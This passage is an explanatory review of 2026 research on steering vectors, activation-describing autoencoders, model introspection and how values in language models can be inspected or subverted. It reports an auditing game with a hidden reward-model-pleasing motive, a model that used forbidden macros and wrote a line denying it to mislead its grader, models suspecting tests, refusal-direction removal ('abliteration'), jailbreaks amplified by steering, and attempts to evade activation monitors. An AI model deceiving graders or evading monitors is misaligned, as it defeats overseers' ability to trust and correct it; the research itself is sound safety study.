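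An inspector who found no "evil" direction in gpt-oss would therefore have been wrong to conclude that the model had none. The researchers did not compare the vector with random vectors of the same length, so some of the effect may come from general disruption.

They also steered Qwen with two vectors at once, for all 171 pairs of the 19 general traits. Both traits stayed strong in 64 pairs, one dominated in 67, and both weakened in 40. So adding the vectors combined the traits, even roughly, in only 37% of pairs. These were averaged vectors, so the objection to Hewitt's vectors has less force here. The failures may have a more mundane explanation: two full-strength vectors at right angles sum to a vector 1.41 times as long as either one, and steering too strongly harms any answer. Both traits weakened only when the model had expressed neither of them by default.

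### Putting activations into words

An inspector using a persona vector has to name the trait first. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that describes activations without anyone specifying what to look for.

A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a short description of it. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training reduces the error

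‖h − R(z)‖²,

where h is the activation, scaled to length 1, z is the description, and R(z) is the reconstruction. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser when its description allows a close reconstruction. The researchers measure success as

1 − (average error) / (average squared distance of h from the mean activation).

If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean and the average error is 0.15, the score is 0.7. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

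This training doesn't reward descriptions for being true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues kept them readable by first training both copies on summaries written by another Claude model. To check whether the two copies had developed a private code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

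The descriptions still contain many false details, such as the title of a historical source that the text never mentioned. Broad themes are more reliable, and so are claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens.

Editing a description can also provide a way to change what the model does. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", the description of its activation mentioned this. The researchers rewrote the description to fit "mouse", reconstructed an activation from each version, and used the difference between the two activations as a steering vector. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time, so the description had captured, if imperfectly, something the model was using.

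To test whether the method helps with values, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues set up an auditing game. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose hidden motive was to do whatever it believed would score highly with reward models, the automated graders that developers use in training. It had learned of 52 supposed biases in these graders from invented documents, such as favouring chocolate in recipes, and had been trained further to act on 47 of them without admitting why. An AI agent questioned the target and won if it identified the motive behind the odd behaviour.

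In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents that could not see the target's training data succeeded in 12% to 15% of audits with the autoencoder and less than 3% without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. This is a clear improvement, but most audits still failed. The autoencoder helped agents connect odd habits they had already seen to their common cause, but it did not help them find many more.

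The choice of layer mattered a great deal. Descriptions from just before the middle of the network referred to graders' biases in general, while those from two-thirds of the way through mentioned only particular biases, so an inspector who chose the later layer would have missed the motive behind the model's habits. When agents could search the text from the first training stage, which contained the invented documents, searching worked well and the autoencoder provided no benefit.

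We would expect a value carried by broad modulation to produce a single motive behind dozens of habits, but the experiment does not establish how the model carried that motive. A value stored purely as gain might be harder for this method to find. If a robot amplifies signals from children threefold, the activation before the amplifier is the same as in a robot that doesn't amplify them, so the method would describe both as "child ahead". The difference appears only after the amplifier, and even there a description might mention the child but not how much weight the robot gives the signal.

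The method is also too slow for constant monitoring. The verbaliser generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would take about 5 million tokens. A probe needs only one multiplication per dimension and can run continuously.

Inspectors can also use the descriptions to check their own tests. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while programming, the descriptions suggested in 16% of transcripts that Claude suspected a test, though it never wrote this down. The figure was 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1% for real conversations. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its behavior in that test is a poor guide to its behavior elsewhere, whether modulation or something else carries its values.

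### Can a model notice that someone is steering it?

Inspection would be much easier if a model could report its own modulation. Models that haven't been trained to do this are poor at it, as the experiments with the pain direction showed. *LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 2026) reviews a year of experiments that tested whether models notice concepts injected into their activations, and calls the results "fairly messy". Other factors can explain much of the apparent self-knowledge, although Shiller thinks the models most likely to have real self-knowledge are ones that only their developers can examine directly.

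In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models to detect and name concepts injected into them as vectors. The training used vectors for 500 concepts, such as "London", added two-thirds of the way through each model. They then tested the models on 121 new concepts. Qwen 2.5 32B did best, detecting 95.5% of the injections, compared with 7.9% before training, and naming the right concept 71.2% of the time. Llama 3 8B detected only 43.3%. None of the trained models reported an injection when there was none.

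In theory, how easy a push is to detect depends on the ratio

α·√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v),

where α is the strength of the push, v its direction, and Σ describes how the activations ordinarily vary. If v has length 1 and the activations vary along it independently of other directions, with standard deviation σ, the ratio is simply α/σ. A push of 1 then scores 2 along a quiet direction with σ = 0.5 but only 0.5 along a noisy one with σ = 2. As this predicts, detection rose sharply with strength. Gemma 2 9B noticed almost nothing below a strength of 1 and more than 90% of injections at 2.

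The trained models did not learn to detect modulation in general. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa computed vectors for the same concepts by other methods, Gemma detected most of those that pointed in nearly the same direction as the training vectors, but fewer than 10% of the others. It also detected only 6% of random vectors of the same length. The models could therefore fail to report a value carried along a direction unlike those used in training.

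Training the models to detect steering also did not help them resist it. In one test, researchers steered five models towards wrong answers to factual questions. The trained versions gave the intended wrong answer 4 to 25 percentage points more often than the originals. This was partly because strong steering made the originals produce nonsense, while the trained versions still gave fluent wrong answers. Detecting steering, identifying it and controlling the resulting behaviour were therefore separate abilities within a single model.

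Qwen 2.5 32B also complied with more harmful requests after it was trained for awareness. Without any steering, its compliance on a set of these requests rose from 1% before the training to 23% afterwards. Other work has found that even light fine-tuning can weaken refusals, so the increase may come from fine-tuning in general rather than from awareness. Testing a copy of the model with the same amount of unrelated fine-tuning would help settle this.

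Gemma also lost a lot of general ability. It was trained with a low-rank adapter, which the researchers could scale up or down.

| Scale of the adapter | Injections detected | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 73.9% | 82.8% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 70.9% | 78.1% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 58.0% | 33.2% |
| 1 | 95% | 51.1% | 13.0% |

A model that can sense its own activations might also learn to change them, and so evade detection by a probe. Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, using a method from experiments in which people watch a measure of their own brain activity and learn to control it. They told a model to raise or lower a score calculated from its activations, and showed it the new score after every turn.

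When the models could write their own sentences, Gemma 4 31B moved its score by 24 points on a 100-point scale. But other similarly capable models could write sentences that moved Gemma's score just as far, so Gemma did not need special access to its own activations. The researchers then made each model repeat a fixed sentence, which meant it could change only how it processed the words. Seven of the ten models showed no control. In the other three, the score differed by at most 2 points between instructions to raise it and instructions to lower it.

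A further test used fixed sentences that a safety monitor would flag, such as a deceptive answer. None of the eight models learned to lower the monitor's score, and one learned to raise it slightly. Baldelli and colleagues conclude that this kind of control may not yet threaten activation monitors. The models had 9 to 32 billion parameters, so larger ones might do better. Training a model against a probe, rather than just showing it the score, can make the probe less reliable.

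### Reading an explicit objective

Anyone can detect an explicit objective by opening the file that contains it, and reading the text usually makes the objective much easier to interpret. But reading it is not enough to predict what the model will do, because the text may not be what governs the model's behavior.

In a small example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Without the formula, the model always gave an odd number. With it, the model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. An inspector could have read both objectives but could not have predicted from them which would win. The descriptions of the model's activations did refer to the reward, and when the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in them and steered the model with the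 difference, odd numbers became much more common. The effect depended on details of the prompt and seems not to occur in the public version of the model.

A more worrying case arose in the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The model's instructions prohibited macros, a kind of programming shortcut, but it used one and added a line to its code stating that it had not. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model thought of the line as a way to mislead the grader, but none of this appeared in its written reasoning.

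Asking a model about its objectives is no more reliable than reading them in the prompt. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four open models while the models either filled in questionnaires about risk or performed risky tasks. The directions that controlled what the models reported about their risk-taking were largely separate from those that controlled what they did. An inspector could therefore easily mistake the direction that controls a model's answers for the one that controls its behavior.

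A written objective gives the inspector a definite prediction to test. If the rule is to admit uncertainty, the inspector can ask questions that have no known answer and count how often the system admits it doesn't know. With modulation, someone first has to work out what the signal is for, and the persona-vector audit and the auditing game suggest that this is possible but laborious and often unsuccessful. So modulation is probably harder to interpret. The disadvantage in predicting behavior is smaller, because in both cases the inspector has to run the system to see what it does.

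The delivery robots show how small the difference can be. The robot with the written rule incurs a penalty of, say, 10 for each fast pass near a child, so an inspector can work out that it will take any detour with a penalty below 10. For the robot with the amplifier, the inspector would have to measure how strongly its circuits respond to children and to speed. But the written rule applies only when the robot recognises a child, and both robots use a trained network for that. If a child in a dinosaur costume produces a signal of 0.4 instead of 1, the amplifier raises it to only 1.2, which does not outweigh a speed signal of 2. The robot with the written rule may not recognise the child at all, and the inspector could not learn this from reading the rule.

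## Are values carried by modulation harder to subvert?

How hard a value is to subvert depends partly on who can access the mechanism that carries it. A saboteur could disable the second delivery robot's caution by turning down one amplifier, but would first need access to the robot's circuits.

### Who can change the signal

The company that develops a language model can change the model's activations, its instructions and the reward function used in training. It can also give others some of this access. The Decoder reports that Anthropic tested an interface that let outside developers strengthen some of Claude's internal features, though not in finished products.

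Anyone who downloads a model's weights has similar control over their own copy. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues note that over 9,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, have "abliterated" in their names. The word means someone has removed the direction behind the model's refusals. Some have millions of downloads.

Another AI can also make such changes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made a small open model, Qwen3.5 0.8B, better at mathematics by writing a short program that edited its weights. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (ZhiW, 2026) showed that this edit amounts to steering. It pushes the activations along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends on the activations themselves. The edit had a harmless purpose, to stop the model from repeating itself, but an AI with the same access could change other behaviour too.

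Users of a chat service cannot edit the activations, but everything they write affects them. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe how text and steering combine. On their account, a model acts as if it were estimating which character it should play. Examples in the prompt provide evidence for a character, while steering changes how likely that character seemed beforehand. In simplified form, the log-odds that the model answers in character are

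b + a·m + k·N^(1−α),

where b is the model's initial tendency, m the steering strength, N the number of examples, and a, k and α are constants. Because α lies between 0 and 1, each further example adds less than the one before.

Suppose b = −5, k = 1 and α = 0.5. Without steering, the chance of an answer in character is 5% after 4 examples, 27% after 16 and 73% after 36. If steering lowers the log-odds by 2, the chance after 36 examples falls to 27%. The developer's signal and the user's text therefore both shift the log-odds, and when the chance is near 50%, a small change in either can have a large effect.

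Bigelow and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, with five characters such as a narcissist and a moral nihilist. Their full model predicted the results at steering strengths left out of the fit, with an average correlation of 0.98. But the language model only answered yes-or-no questions about whether it would say something, so the tests measured how it described itself.

Role-play prompts can also affect a model's behaviour. When Lu and colleagues prompted three models to play malicious roles, the share of harmful answers rose from 0.5–4.5% to 65–89%. Steering the models towards the ordinary assistant reduced this share considerably, usually because the models redirected their answers to something harmless. Users can shift a model along the same axis by accident, for instance by asking for creative writing in a rougher, more ironic voice.

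The table compares this access with access to an explicit objective.

| Who | Modulating signal | Written instruction | Reward function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Can change it directly | Can rewrite it | Can change it and retrain the model |
| Holder of open weights | Can change it in their own copy | Can rewrite it | Can retrain their copy with a different one |
| User of a chat service | Can shift it through text | Can argue against it | Cannot change it |

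Anyone who could change a written instruction could also change the modulation. A reward function is safer from users, but it offers no protection once training ends. Changes to an instruction are easier to notice than changes to modulation, since anyone who can see the instruction can compare the old and new text.

### One point of attack or many?

A value spread across many units is hard to subvert if an attacker can only damage the units one at a time, but it can be removed all at once if the units depend on a shared signal. Suppose 1,000 units each add 0.003 to the log-odds of refusing a harmful request, for a total of 3. Disabling ten of them lowers the total only to 2.97. But if all 1,000 respond to one signal, as the cells in the receptor equation do, removing that signal lowers the total to 0.

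Refusal in language models seems to be like this. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) asked how many directions it takes to control a behaviour reliably, meaning to both produce and suppress it while keeping the answers coherent. For refusals that come from safety training, one direction was enough in both models they tested, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B. Adding a written instruction to refuse harmful requests did not change this.

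Several different directions worked about equally well, so an attacker could use any one of them to subvert the value. An inspector who protected or monitored only one would leave the others open.

However, when a model refused harmless questions because its instructions told it to refuse everything, even five directions together did not reliably control the refusals. Behaviour produced by an instruction may be harder to control through the activations, though anyone with access to the activations could usually delete the instruction instead. But Wang and colleagues looked for directions that separate refusals from helpful answers. The general tendency to follow instructions, which Han and colleagues found in their work on prompted values, might have been a better target.

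### When harmless steering weakens refusals

If many behaviours share a few directions, people can also damage a value accidentally. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested this on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They steered the models towards or away from traits with no obvious connection to refusal, such as openness and self-awareness, and counted how many of 100 harmful requests succeeded.

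Steering usually changed the success rate of plain harmful requests by less than 15 percentage points. When the requests included a simple jailbreak (wording meant to get around a model's refusals), steering raised the rate by up to 57 points or lowered it by up to 50. A trait's meaning was a poor predictor of its effect. Steering towards sycophancy generally made harmful requests more successful, as one might expect, but steering towards coordination with other AIs made them less successful.

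Li and colleagues explain the pattern geometrically. They computed a refusal direction in the usual way, from harmful and harmless requests, and measured its cosine with each steering vector. In five of the six models, the correlation between this cosine and the effect of steering on the success of one type of jailbreak was between −0.92 and −0.95. Steering weakened refusal when the vector pointed partly against the refusal direction and strengthened it when the vector pointed partly along it. The smallest model showed no such relation.

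In Qwen 2.5 14B, each 0.1 decrease in the cosine between the steering vector and the refusal direction was associated with an increase of about 18 percentage points in the success rate per unit of steering strength. This relation was steeper in larger Qwen models. Vectors that pointed along the refusal direction also made the models refuse many harmless requests.

Suppose the third entry of an activation represents refusal and someone steers with (4, 0, −1). The 4 produces the intended trait, while the −1 reduces refusal. An obvious fix is to remove the refusal component and steer with (4, 0, 0). When Li and colleagues removed this component from their steering vectors, the average change in the success rate shrank by only about 15% to 25% in the five larger models. The refusal direction therefore predicts the damage much better than it explains it. They suggest that refusal depends on further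 directions, or that later layers recreate the part they removed. Wang and colleagues found several working directions, which makes the first explanation plausible.

### Separating the cost from the effect

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, looked for a better direction to remove. Instead of starting from a known refusal direction, they let an algorithm search for a direction r, of length 1, and corrected the steering vector v to

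v* = v − (r·v)·r.

The search minimises a loss L_safety, which is high when the steered model is less likely than the unsteered one to begin a refusal of a harmful request. It has to meet two conditions. The corrected vector must have nearly the same effect as the original on the trait (L_effect ≤ ε), and it must not cause more refusals of harmless requests (L_false ≤ 0). The algorithm combines all three into

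L_safety + λ₁·(L_effect − ε) + λ₂·L_false.

After each step, the method raises λ₁ or λ₂ if its condition fails and lowers it if the condition holds by a margin. For example, if the search starts to weaken the intended trait, λ₁ grows until preserving the trait outweighs further gains in safety.

The table gives the average success rate of harmful requests across three traits and seven kinds of prompt, including plain requests.

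| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

The correction also worked on the three of the seven kinds that were absent from the search. On average, the corrected vectors kept 88% of the original effect in Qwen 14B and slightly strengthened it in the other two models. Refusals of harmless requests rose by at most about four percentage points.

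So most of the damage was a side effect of steering that developers could remove. The separation isn't perfect, though. When Li and Kasneci dropped both conditions for one trait in Llama, refusals of harmless requests rose by about 50 points and the trait disappeared. In the one case they tested, removing two directions instead of one also reduced the intended effect by more than half. They studied only models with up to 14 billion parameters, and developers have to know which kind of safety they want to protect before they can search for a correction.

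### Misalignment from steering alone

Emergent misalignment normally comes from fine-tuning. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, found that a steering vector can produce a similar result without changing the weights. They fine-tuned copies of six open models on insecure code, took the average difference between each copy's activations and the original's, and steered the original with that difference. For 313 harmful requests, the table shows the share of answers that another language model judged both harmful and coherent.

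| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Original with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0% | 12% | 18% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.3% | 13% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0% | 20% | 23% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 2% | 22% | 58% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3% | 2% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2% | 1% | 20% |

Most of the requests were unrelated to insecure code, and the effect appeared in every category of harm in two sets of tests. Vectors from models trained on secure code had no comparable effect, so steering in general was not the cause. In the largest Qwen3.5 model, a few directions accounted for most of the change, which again suggests that control is concentrated.

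"Broad misalignment" may be too strong a description. Both sets of tests consist of harmful requests, so they mainly measure whether a model complies. The misaligned models that Betley and colleagues described usually still refused such requests, so the steering in this study may mainly have weakened refusal. Steering and fine-tuning are also hard to compare because their strengths have no common scale. Very strong steering brought the share of harmful answers back to zero, but only because the answers became incoherent.

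Making these vectors still required fine-tuning, but once a vector exists, others can apply it to the same model without any training. Cao and colleagues conclude that safety tests should cover a model together with whatever steering its operator applies. Testing the weights alone would have shown only the original model's good behavior.

### Models that return to the task

Some models partly resist steering without being trained to. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them towards something irrelevant. When Llama 3.3 70B had to explain probability while being steered towards body positions, it began with standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote that it had made a mistake, started again and gave a mostly sensible explanation, although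 the steering was still active.

When steered, Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of its answers and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. The four smaller models did so in less than 1%. Without steering, none of the models restarted in 7,892 trials. These figures include only explicit restarts, so a model that returned to the subject without comment would not count.

Twenty-six internal features differed in activity between answers that matched their questions and answers that did not. Disabling them cut the share of answers with repeated attempts from 7.4% to 5.5%, while disabling random features with similar activity did not reduce it. The 26 features therefore contribute to the repeated attempts but don't fully explain them.

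The model can restart an answer without detecting the steering itself. McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered copy the off-topic beginnings of steered answers. The copy restarted 7% to 13.5% of the time, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in a matched test. About 95% of the copy's corrections succeeded, compared with about half under steering. Reading the text was apparently enough for the model to detect the problem, and steering made the problem harder to fix.

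The improvement after a restart is harder to explain. Text written under continued steering scored 8.7 for relevance with no on-topic text to build on, 30.4 after an on-topic passage from an unsteered answer, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. On-topic text therefore explains about half of the improvement. The rest might come from the wording of the correction or from an internal process that opposes the steering.

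This resistance grew stronger when Llama 3.3 70B was prompted to get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, with successful recoveries rising from 3.8% to 14.8%. Fine-tuning a smaller model on examples of self-correction made it restart more often, but the restarts were no more likely to succeed.

This fits Fonseca Rivera and Africa's finding that models trained to detect steering did not resist it. In one such model, the later layers gradually turned the signals for different concepts towards a common direction, which led the model to report an injection. Nothing in this process cancelled the original steering.

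We can't yet conclude much about values from this. A paragraph about body positions in an answer about probability is easy to recognise as a mistake. But a model steered towards dishonesty could stay on the subject throughout, so its text might give it no reason to restart. McKenzie and colleagues leave steering towards harmful conduct as an open question.

### Resistance and correction

McKenzie and colleagues point out that a model cannot distinguish helpful steering from harmful steering. If it resists an attacker steering it towards dishonesty, it may also resist a developer steering it towards truthfulness. Suppose resistance cancels 80% of any push. A push of 5 then has an effect of only 1, whether it comes from the attacker or the developer. Either could push harder, but that risks making the text incoherent.

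Making a model more willing to accept correction from people can also make it easier to misuse, but in at least one case developers could avoid most of this effect. When Li and Kasneci steered Llama 3.1 8B towards this willingness, called corrigibility, the success rate of harmful requests rose by 18 percentage points, perhaps because the model became more willing to go along with anyone. With their corrected version of the steering, the increase was less than 2 points, and the model's answers showed just as much corrigibility.

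Another approach is to resist changes from some sources but not others. Activation capping, which Lu and colleagues used to keep models close to the ordinary assistant, partly does this. A user's text cannot move the activations past the limit, but the developer can change the limit at any time. This distinction holds only while the developer controls the weights, because someone with their own copy can remove the cap, just as they can remove a written instruction from the system prompt.

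Low resistance does not guarantee that correction will work either. Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors by steering 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. A direction from an earlier study on detecting backdoors worked no better than random ones, and no single steering intervention removed the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction made from the trigger itself worked better, but normally only the person who planted the backdoor would know the trigger.
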